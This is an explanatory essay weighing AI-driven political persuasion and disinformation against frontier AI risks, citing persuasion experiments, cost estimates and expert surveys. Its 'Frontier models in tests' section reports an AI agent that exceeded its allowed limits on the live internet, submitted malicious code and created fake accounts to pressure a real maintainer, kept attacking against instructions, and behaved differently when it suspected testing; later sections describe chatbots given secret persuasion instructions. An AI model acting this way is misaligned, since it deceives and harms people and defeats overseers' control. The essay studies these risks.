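Williams (2024) made a broader case in *AI-based disinformation is probably not a major threat to democracy*. He posted the essay in February on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. It covers only disinformation, which is misinformation spread deliberately, in Western democracies.

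Williams starts by denying that online disinformation is the root of modern political problems. He argues that people who already despise the establishment seek out stories that justify the feeling. Even if he is right, AI could still make things worse, because the stories can increase the distrust that led people to them. A minor cause can also be worth tackling if it is easier to change than the major ones.

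His second point is that political persuasion is extremely hard. He recalls asking an acquaintance who was worried about AI and elections whether she feared that disinformation would trick her into voting for the Conservatives, a party she hates, and she saw his point. Her case is a good test of whether AI can convert a committed opponent, but a propagandist would do better to target undecided voters, or supporters of the other side who might stay at home.

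Third, Williams argues that media markets follow demand. Nearly everything people post online goes unnoticed, and he reports that the median YouTube video has 40 views and no likes. A source that wins an audience by lying also gives its rivals a reason to expose it. But he concedes that exposure by mainstream media does little damage to sources whose followers already distrust those media. Exposure may also do little damage to an operation that can replace its personas.

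The last and most distinctive point is that governments, large media companies and other established institutions will have stronger AI than their challengers, so they can outdo whatever the challengers do with it. Williams noted that GPT-4 would refuse to defend the claim that Trump had won the 2020 election but would readily rebut it.

Having stronger AI may not help much, since Musser found that a propagandist loses little by switching to a slightly worse model that is free to download. Rebuttals don't necessarily offset propaganda either, because people who see the propaganda may never see the rebuttal. And an establishment does not always support democracy. Simon considers elected leaders with authoritarian instincts a far more serious danger than persuasive AI, and those leaders would be on the better-equipped side. Williams recognises this problem and thinks the more realistic worry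 is that AI will entrench official narratives and drown out dissent.

### Countries with weaker media

Most of the sceptics' evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge this and don't rule out greater harm elsewhere. They argue that low demand limits the harm, but if corruption increases the demand for conspiracy theories, corrupt countries will have less of this protection. Weak media systems also lack the other protections they describe, such as trusted newspapers and professional fact-checkers. The Integrity Institute article adds that platforms train their safety tools mainly on English-language content, so more harmful posts get through in countries like Ethiopia and Myanmar.

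Simon and Altay warn against assuming that people in poorer countries are more gullible, and attribute the difference between countries to institutions. They also argue that an autocrat who has already fixed an election's result doesn't need AI to persuade anyone. This argument applies only to elections, and they admit that the evidence is thin. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) defend the sceptical view in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, but they expect some of AI's greatest political effects to come from states that control its development and can build the regime's preferred narratives into it.

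### The costs of alarm

Simon and Altay think exaggerated warnings are themselves harmful. Attention to deepfakes can distract from older threats to elections, such as purges of voter rolls and the intimidation of election officials. Warnings may also spread the distrust they are meant to prevent. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues found in an experiment with 897 Canadian adults that information about generative AI made participants find news less believable.

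But the warnings may have helped limit AI's disruption of the 2024 elections, so the fact that there was little disruption doesn't prove them wrong. Simon and Altay accept this possibility, and also that overreacting may on average do less harm than underreacting.

### What has changed since 2023

The premise that most people follow little political news has held up best. Nyhan and colleagues still expect this to be true however much AI people use, and they still expect lasting changes in mass opinion to be difficult to achieve. Better image generators have not made cheap fakes less useful, either.

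The technical premises are out of date, but the conclusion about personalisation still holds. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier could say that language models held no direct information about their users. ChatGPT and Gemini have since gained memory features, and models can guess a stranger's location or occupation from ordinary Reddit posts. But Simon points out that in the large study by the UK's AI Security Institute, chatbots persuaded people mostly by including a lot of information in their arguments, and personalisation helped only a little.

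The premise that persuasion is hard holds for adverts and single posts, but chatbots do change political opinions in conversation. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, describes four experiments in which AI persuaded people more reliably than human experts did. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, welcomes such results because the persuasion comes mostly from evidence and argument. But LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate.

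AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* offers a common summary of the sceptical view, that generative AI lowers costs for bad actors but gives them no new capabilities. That is still a fair description of AI-generated posts and pictures. It fits AI conversations less well, because no propagandist could previously hire enough people to answer each voter's objections privately, at any hour, across a whole country.

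Williams's position has also changed. According to Hvylya's *Anti-Social Media*, he now argues that language models systematically shift public opinion away from populism and towards expert consensus. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces "technocratising", a word for this effect, to an essay he published in March 2026. The new argument fits his earlier point about the establishment's advantage, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that persuasion is difficult. If chatbots can move public opinion towards the experts, they have already overcome the obstacles of reach and trust, and a company or government that controlled them might be able to move it in another direction.

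## The case that frontier capabilities are the greater danger

Many people who worry most about frontier capabilities accept that ordinary chatbots can harm politics, but they think the most advanced systems could do far worse and that preventing this should come first. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

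People who see frontier capabilities as the greater danger worry that humans might lose control of an AI system that pursues goals its makers never intended. They also worry that AI might help someone create a new disease or attack the computers that run hospitals and power grids. Grey and Segerie argue that, with AI's help, one determined person might do what once took a team of experts.

### Severity and permanence

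Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, now about 800 million people, but still allows for recovery. The 1918 flu pandemic, one of their historical examples, killed 50 to 100 million. An outcome of this size can deserve priority even if it is unlikely, because a 1% chance of 800 million deaths means 8 million expected deaths.

Some outcomes would also be permanent. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, but also a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever remove. People usually picture a single decisive event, which the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts with damage that accumulates. The loss from such a catastrophe would include everything later generations might have done, and Grey and Segerie add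 that nobody could learn from the mistake and do better next time.

Small risks also add up differently when the harm is permanent. If the chance of an irreversible catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 0.1% a year, it is about 90%. If the harm is recoverable, a country that averages ten calm years between propaganda crises and takes five years to recover from each will spend a third of its time in crisis, but it will recover each time.

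There is some historical evidence that societies recover from propaganda. West Germany became a stable democracy soon after 12 years of Nazi rule. But that recovery came after other countries had defeated the regime, and it did nothing for the people the regime had killed. A worldwide tyranny would have no outsiders to defeat it. Grey and Segerie class a permanent totalitarian regime as an existential risk, and the failure of democratic institutions under AI-powered disinformation as catastrophic but recoverable. So the argument from permanence supports treating frontier risks as the greater danger only if political damage doesn't lead to such a regime.

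### Speed

Societies mostly make new technologies safe by trial and error. Cars became safer because engineers and lawmakers studied crashes, which were frequent but each did limited damage. This method fails if the first serious error is enormous, or if the damage spreads before anyone can respond. A disease whose cases double every three days would go from 100 cases to more than 100,000 in a month. Malicious software that copies itself could spread even faster.

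Political damage usually leaves more time to correct it. Even if a last-minute fake succeeds, the country survives. A court can order a new election, and voters who regret their choice can vote again in a few years.

The argument from speed is easiest to make for diseases and cyberattacks, which have precedents, while loss of control has none on a large scale. Loss of control would require AI systems that act for long periods without supervision and ignore the limits people set for them, and for years the case that they might do so rested largely on thought experiments.

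### Frontier models in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models, sometimes on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quotes the institute's finding that a version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed one range in six of ten attempts and a second in three of ten. No model had completed the second range before. The fear of large cyberattacks depends on this sort of ability, though success on a simulated network doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended bank.

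A test in July 2026 bears more directly on loss of control. UK AISI asked AI agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave them internet access and turned off some of the usual safeguards. Its *Incident Report* says agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In October, AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) described the most serious case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

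Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. Deception was one of the ways it found to pursue its task. The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July, but monitoring raised the alarm only on the morning of the 28th. Staff responded quickly, stopping the tests within about an hour, but the agents may have had up to three days to act before then.

The model often said in its reasoning that the maintainer was a fictional character in the exercise, which would be a reassuring explanation for its behaviour. To test this explanation, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation and gave the model increasing evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With enough of this evidence, the model usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person,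 but it kept attacking at the same rate. It attacked in 3 of 25 attempts even when its notes contained an explicit instruction not to. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, if asked, that doing so would cause real harm.

The maintainer in these reruns was simulated, so a model that suspected this would have been right. Järviniemi and colleagues left one model out of this comparison because it suspected a simulation too often for its results to mean much. They also think a newer Anthropic model may have behaved better partly because it was more aware that someone might be testing it. Both good and bad behaviour in a test are therefore hard to interpret.

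The original incident avoids this problem but has others. AISI acknowledges that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, although it also broke the limits in some runs with sound instructions. Such events also seem to be rare. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of its models' activity for *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and found four cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In all four, someone had connected the model to the internet by mistake and told it that it was in a simulation.

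Still, Anthropic called what happened at AISI "a serious failure of alignment", alignment being how reliably a model acts as people intend (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). Earlier in the year, the company had called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model but said it probably posed the "greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* uses Anthropic's own comparison to a mountain guide to explain how both could be true, since a more skilful guide may lead climbers into more dangerous places.

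This evidence makes it much harder to dismiss deceptive, autonomous AI as science fiction. It is weaker evidence that such AI would cause a catastrophe, because one alert person was enough to stop the attack. The frontier case is in roughly the same position as the argument about AI swarms. In both, researchers have seen the components work, but the disaster is a forecast.

### Better manipulators

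If more capable systems are also better manipulators, then making frontier AI safe would also reduce political harm. Experiments must determine whether persuasiveness grows with model size, but a system can also manipulate people by planning well, even if each message it writes is ordinary. Mythos 5 did this on a tiny scale when it invented several people to pressure one person. Schroeder and colleagues fear the same technique in politics, with thousands of personas. One agent in the AISI tests left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Training that reliably prevented such behaviour would also be valuable in politics.

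But it would cover only part of the problem. It would not change the free models that propagandists can already run privately, or stop honest users from flooding an agency with submissions. Alignment also doesn't help much when the harmful goal comes from the user, unless the model refuses.

### What experts and the public fear most

The best recent evidence on expert opinion is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed experts between September and November 2025. From 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts picked the three they were "most concerned about causing harm over the next 5 years". Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%. Disinformation and influence campaigns got 22.1%, and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities each got 21.6%. By this measure, experts are almost as worried about the information environment as about the dangers usually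 associated with frontier AI.

The gap was clearer in a second set of questions, in which the experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions. The average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.8% for false or misleading information. But averaged over all levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, false information scored 3.44 out of 5 and dangerous capabilities 3.49. The experts' estimates for these two risks therefore differed mainly in the worst cases, which is where they should differ if the argument from severity is right.

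The study's definition of catastrophe was much broader than Ord's. It included more than a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion, or "global democratic collapse", so the 21.5% figure is not an estimate of the chance of extinction. The categories also overlap, since "dangerous capabilities" included persuasion and political strategy, while "false information" covered only falsehoods that AI spreads inadvertently. Experts gave estimates only for subjects they said they knew about, so the 21.5% and 12.8% figures came from partly different groups of people.

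Polls of the public are harder to compare, because someone can agree that extinction from AI is a worrying risk and still worry more about misinformation. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in 2024.

More recent polls show that both fears are common. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others, which could mean propaganda, but also fraud or weapons. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that this concern rose from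 42% to 61% among US liberals between 2023 and 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

Political fears also rank high. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports a Chapman University survey in which Americans feared what AI might do to politics or the economy more than they feared cyberterrorism or climate change. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), which surveyed the public and people who work with AI, found that inaccurate information was one of the most pressing concerns, as the Pew Research Center had also found in 2025. None of this shows which danger is greater, but it counts against the idea that only specialists worry about extinction, or that the public has forgotten about misinformation.

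### Replies

Critics of the frontier-first view dispute the probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* itself warns that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than people with a record of accurate forecasting, and that those who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried. It cites forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, using a stricter definition of more than 800 million deaths. Those figures imply an expected toll of at least 80,000 people at the low end and 2.8 million at the high end. Even 80,000 deaths is a great many, but an argument that multiplies a huge loss by a tiny probability is only as reliable as the probability, and these estimates differ by a factor of 35.

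Comparing such a toll with political harm also requires weighing lives against institutions, and there is no agreed way to do that. The survey put more than a million deaths on the same level as authoritarian lock-in, but acknowledges that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. Anyone who accepts the higher figure will consider political risks much more serious.

Another reply is that AI is already causing political harm, through overloaded courts and faked recordings, whereas no AI system has caused a catastrophe. This is a good reason to act on political harm now, but a weaker reason to put it first, partly because the sceptics doubt that the harm so far is large. And if a society waits for an irreversible catastrophe before taking the risk seriously, it will be too late to use what it learns.

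One reply is that a country with damaged politics may be unable to govern frontier AI. The experts in the survey assigned the most responsibility for nearly every risk to governments and regulators and to the developers of general-purpose AI. They also estimated that practical, cost-effective precautions would cut the chance of dangerous capabilities causing a catastrophe from 21.5% to about 12%. A country too divided or distrustful to adopt those precautions would forgo a reduction of almost ten percentage points, which is not far short of the 12.8% chance they gave of false information causing a catastrophe directly. The comparison is rough because companies could take some precautions voluntarily, as they promise in their safety frameworks, and because ordinary political gridlock can block a law even when AI plays no part.

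Someone who ranks frontier risk first can accept most of this reply. It treats political damage as a risk factor, something that makes another catastrophe more likely, which implies that the catastrophe is the worse outcome. The two sides still disagree about whether there is time to repair politics before the dangerous systems arrive, and about how much of the political damage AI is causing.

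## Can chatbots change political views at scale?

Whether political manipulation belongs among the dangers of frontier AI depends on whether each new generation of chatbots is much more persuasive than the last. If cheap chatbots can already persuade almost as well as the most advanced ones, the danger exists whatever happens at the frontier. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiment on this question. It is the UK AI Security Institute study that Simon discusses.

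In the experiment, 76,977 UK adults had text conversations with one of 19 language models. In each persuasive conversation, the model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues, from housing to national security. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people by about 9.4 points.

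Talking worked better than reading. A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved people 41% more than a 200-word message that GPT-4o had written.

### Computing power and training

The persuasive effect grew by about 1.6 points (1.59) for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's basic training. As a formula,

gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(new computing power ÷ old computing power).

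A model with 100 times the computing power of the largest ones in 2025 would therefore be about 3.2 points more persuasive. That is a real improvement, but each further 1.59 points would take another tenfold increase in computing power. The trend is less certain for commercial models. Among models that companies had finished training by their own methods, the estimated gain was only 0.32 points and may have been zero.

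Further training after a model's initial training made more difference. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-4o seven months apart. They were probably the same size, but the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute points out that this gain is larger than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The researchers also deliberately made models more persuasive. They started with a version of Meta's Llama, a small open model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change a person's mind. At each turn, Llama drafted at least 12 replies and the second model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o.

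GPT-4o took roughly 50 times as much computing power to train. According to the formula, a 50-fold increase adds 1.59 × log₁₀(50), or about 2.7 points. Choosing among drafts therefore helped the small model as much as 50 times the computing power would have. The same method added only about 0.6 points to commercial models.

The small model relied on a version of GPT-4o to choose its replies, and training that version took tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. A propagandist who wanted to copy the method would need something similar, which would take money and effort but not a scientific advance.

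The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers tested eight persuasion strategies, and the most effective told the model to supply facts and evidence. This instruction moved people's views by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some better-known techniques did worse than the plain instruction, including "deep canvassing", in which the persuader listens, builds rapport and shares personal experiences. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

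Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average. The researchers tried giving models a person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and training them on details such as age and party. None of these methods added more than one point. A propagandist would gain more from giving the model a better instruction than from collecting personal data on every voter.

All this is strong evidence that persuasion doesn't depend on a breakthrough, as are older results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists an experiment with 8,221 participants that used a version of GPT-3, which is older than ChatGPT. The AI-written propaganda moved readers by 21.2 points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda.

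### Accuracy and lasting effects

The settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Fact-checking software, which the researchers tested against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, would be inaccurate. The average conversation in the study had about one inaccurate claim.

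Falsehoods don't seem to make a chatbot more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, inaccurate claims appear because a model pushed to produce many claims runs out of good ones. If so, a chatbot that sticks to the truth could still be very persuasive, provided it has enough true material for its side.

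A month after people talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the shift in their views remained, so someone who had moved 10 points would still be about 4 points from where they started. A conversation in the last week before an election is therefore worth much more to a campaign than one in the summer.

### A simulation with model voters

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives more weight to capability. In one of its tests, models tried to change how another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, voted on ballot measures on subjects such as school funding. Models that did better on general tests of coding, reasoning and mathematics usually succeeded more often. Success rates ranged from 57% for a small Llama model to 97% for Alibaba's QwQ-32b, which works through problems step by step.

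If people responded the same way, progress at the frontier would matter more than the UK experiment suggests. But QwQ-32b is a medium-sized model that anyone can download. An even smaller Alibaba model, with 8 billion parameters, succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 80% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The laboratory concluded that a model's size doesn't reliably predict how well it manipulates.

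Models are also poor substitutes for people in persuasion tests. In a separate test on controversial topics, Claude Sonnet 4 shifted the opinion of a model standing in for a person in 94% of conversations, but shifted human participants in only 63%. The 63% includes any movement in the intended direction on a ten-point scale, even from 2 to 3.

Still, in the tests on people, which had 8,913 participants, the more capable models also tended to persuade more often, with success rates between 41% and 63%. So better models are probably somewhat more persuasive, and the disagreement is about how much.

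### Chatbots against debaters and adverts

Frontier chatbots have proved more persuasive than expert humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In text conversations, ordinary participants moved people's opinions by 4.7 points and the debaters moved them by 8.3. The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

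The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To find out how much speed and length mattered, the researchers invited 43 of the debaters back and gave them a tool for practising against the AI that had beaten them. In a second contest, one version of the AI had to write at human speed and length. The unrestricted AI still won by about 4 points, but the restricted one did no better than the coached debaters.

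Even the restricted AI was impressively persuasive, matching some of the world's best debaters. But the unrestricted AI's advantage over them came from how much it could write, and small, cheap models also write quickly. The study tested only frontier models, so it doesn't show whether a free model would also beat a debating champion.

Political campaigns rely on adverts far more than on debating champions, so adverts are a more useful comparison. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared a chatbot with a persuasive video on whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that US states charge their own residents. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points. (These points count people who came to support the policy, so they aren't comparable with points on a 100-point agreement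 scale.)

The next generation of models did better in an August 2025 experiment on the same question. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that four newer models raised support by an average of 20.3 points, while a campaign advert raised it by 13.5. The paper concludes that recent gains in general ability have made chatbots substantially more persuasive.

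Better instructions and longer answers may also explain some of the improvement. The earlier chatbot had instructions, drawn from canvassers' training materials, to listen, show compassion and build rapport. This approach is close to the deep canvassing strategy that did badly in the UK experiment. The earlier chatbot also wrote about 260 words in a typical conversation, while the newer models wrote about 610.

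General ability doesn't reliably predict persuasiveness either. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had scored about twice as high on a difficult general exam as an OpenAI model released three months earlier, yet it was the least persuasive of the four overall. Facts and evidence don't always help. The instruction to use them, which worked best in the UK, reduced the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 points to 12.7. A propagandist would have to test each model to learn what works, though such tests are fairly cheap.

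### Votes and political actions

Most of these experiments measured views on policies, about which many people have no firm opinion. Candidate choice is a harder test of persuasion, and the sceptics' best evidence is that ordinary campaigning has almost no effect on it. A 2025 *Nature* study by Lin and colleagues tested 12 models across three elections and found that conversations with AI could shift voters' preferences.

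Lin and colleagues also compared these shifts with the effects of political adverts, but they took the advert figures from earlier experiments. Chen and colleagues object that those experiments had different participants and settings. The *Nature* study is therefore stronger evidence that chatbots can influence people's views of candidates than that they are more persuasive than adverts.

Chatbots have also persuaded people to act, not just to change their preferences, in experiments. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, first released in April 2026, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. A conversation with a persuasive chatbot raised the share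 who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change people's minds, but it was the worst of the eight strategies in the second experiment at getting them to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 points, while a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7. The researchers found no correlation between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. But they compared only eight strategies in one experiment and 15 combinations of model and instructions in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

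Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. So a chatbot can have political effects without changing anyone's mind, by getting sympathetic people to act. A campaign might use one to turn out its own supporters, or to persuade them to send the mass comments that strain public agencies.

Signing a petition takes a minute and costs nothing, so the result may not extend to voting. In another test, Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to a children's charity. But the people in both studies had agreed to take part and talked to a chatbot because researchers paid them to.

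### The cost of reaching voters

The political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as a process with two steps, in which a person must first receive a message and can only then accept it. The experiments above measure acceptance. In their 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues tried to put a price on both steps together:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those reached who change their minds.

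Chen and colleagues first estimated the cost of persuading a voter with adverts. Campaign workers told them that unskippable YouTube adverts cost about $50 per 1,000 views in the 2024 election, or 5 cents per view. In the experiment, the persuasive video had still raised support by about 5 percentage points five weeks later, but participants had to watch carefully, and YouTube viewers don't. Chen and colleagues therefore asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain outside the experiment, and used the lowest answer, 1%. That leaves an effect of 0.05 percentage points, or one persuaded voter per 2,000 views, which cost $100.

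To estimate the cost for chatbots, they ran real adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to one. The adverts cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations, or $3.68 per conversation including about 5 cents of computing. If each conversation has the full 5-point effect, the cost is 3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74 per persuaded voter. Offering people $1 to talk reduced this to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, reduced it to $48.

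The result that chatbots are cheaper than adverts depends on counting only 1% of the advert's effect but 100% of the chatbot's. The same experts' middle estimate was that adverts would keep 14% of their effect, and using that figure completely changes the result.

| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advert, keeping 1% of its effect | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
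| Advert, keeping 14% | $0.05 | 0.7 points | $7 |
| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, users from Meta paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, users from Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

Even the cheapest chatbot method beats adverts on cost per persuaded voter only if adverts keep less than about 2% of their effect. Chen and colleagues had reasons to be pessimistic about adverts, since field experiments often find that campaigning has minimal effects, and experts tend to overestimate how persuasive messages are. But a fair comparison would also reduce the chatbot's effect, though probably by less, because someone who is typing replies is paying attention. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, a persuaded voter would cost between about $340 and $530.

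A "persuaded voter" here is someone who has come to support a policy on college fees. Winning a vote for a candidate would probably cost more by either method.

Reaching many people is harder still. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert offering $1, only 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing the advert to 130 million Americans would produce 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 voters. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to persuade 5,500 voters. A month of YouTube adverts could reach 42 million people and would persuade 21,000 of them if adverts keep 1% of their effect, or 294,000 if they keep 14%.

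Better technology would have a limited effect on the cost. If newer chatbots are 1.5 times as persuasive as the ones in this calculation, the cost falls from between $48 and $74 to between $32 and $49. Making the AI free to run would save only 5 cents per conversation, because almost all the money is spent on getting someone to start talking.

A company that already runs a popular chatbot doesn't have this expense. At 5 cents of computing per conversation and a 5-point effect, it could persuade a voter for $1. That calculation assumes that users would have the same sort of conversations as participants in experiments, and a later study tested that assumption.

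### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball, and people noticed almost at once. A company that wanted to influence its users would presumably be more careful. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measures what a careful attempt could achieve.

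The researchers built a chatbot service with web search and voice features like those of commercial products, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks, and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week about whatever they liked.

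For 1,422 people, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could raise the subject only briefly, and only when a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or money. Another 1,106 used the ordinary chatbot. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but ended the eight weeks with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, like those in earlier experiments.

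The covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect only just distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. When the researchers treated one survey question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a referendum, covert persuasion shifted the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted it by 21.

One reason for the difference is that many people never saw the argument. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see a mention of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story and some suggested topics about money to everyone's home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen a mention, and the chatbot had raised the subject in only about 3.4% of their conversations.

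If the secret instructions affected only the people who saw a mention, the effect on those people is the average effect divided by their share of the sample, 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.06 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues used a stricter count that included only conversations in which the chatbot argued for the side it was supposed to. That reduced the share to 51% and gave an effect of 0.068.

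Both figures are far below 0.36, so limited exposure explains only part of the gap. Reaching everyone would have roughly doubled the effect of covert persuasion. The rest of the gap, a factor of about five, comes from its weaker influence on the people it did reach. This is unsurprising, since the covert mentions typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words about basic income in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities to persuade them had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those who gave it few, but their opinions changed no more.

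Timing may account for some of the rest. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some people in the covert group had last seen an argument weeks earlier. If the open conversation's effect had faded over a month as GPT-4o's did in the UK experiment, it would have fallen from 0.36 to about 0.14, only about twice the 0.068 for people whom covert persuasion reached. This comparison is rough because the rate of fading comes from another country and other issues. Velez and colleagues cancelled the follow-up survey that would have measured it directly.

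A separate experiment tested whether the chatbot could persuade people. Both of the models it used strongly shifted opinions on basic income in open conversations, by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations, so the weak result can't simply mean that the models were incapable of persuasion.

Being subtle also didn't completely hide the attempt. The covert group was slightly more likely than the ordinary group to say the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't use it less during the experiment, but the researchers were paying them to use it. A company that did this might lose customers, particularly if a newspaper reported it.

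### A small shift among many users

A shift of 1 point could matter because a popular chatbot has so many users. Suppose 20 million users oppose a policy that the chatbot's owner favours. If covert persuasion won over 1% of them, the policy would gain 200,000 supporters, which could decide a close referendum.

The experiment doesn't establish that this would happen. The margin of error on the 1-point estimate runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7, so the true result for those 20 million people could be anywhere from 320,000 supporters lost to 740,000 gained. With this many participants, the experiment could reliably detect only a shift of about 4 points or more on the referendum question. The result rules out a shift close to the 21 points from an open conversation, but not one of a point or two.

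Persuasion was probably easier in the study than it would be in an election. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because most Americans have no settled view on it and because it comes up naturally in conversations about work. Economic problems appeared in 1.8% of conversations on their service, but immigration appeared in only 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. A company that wanted its chatbot to change votes on abortion would rarely have a chance to raise the subject naturally.

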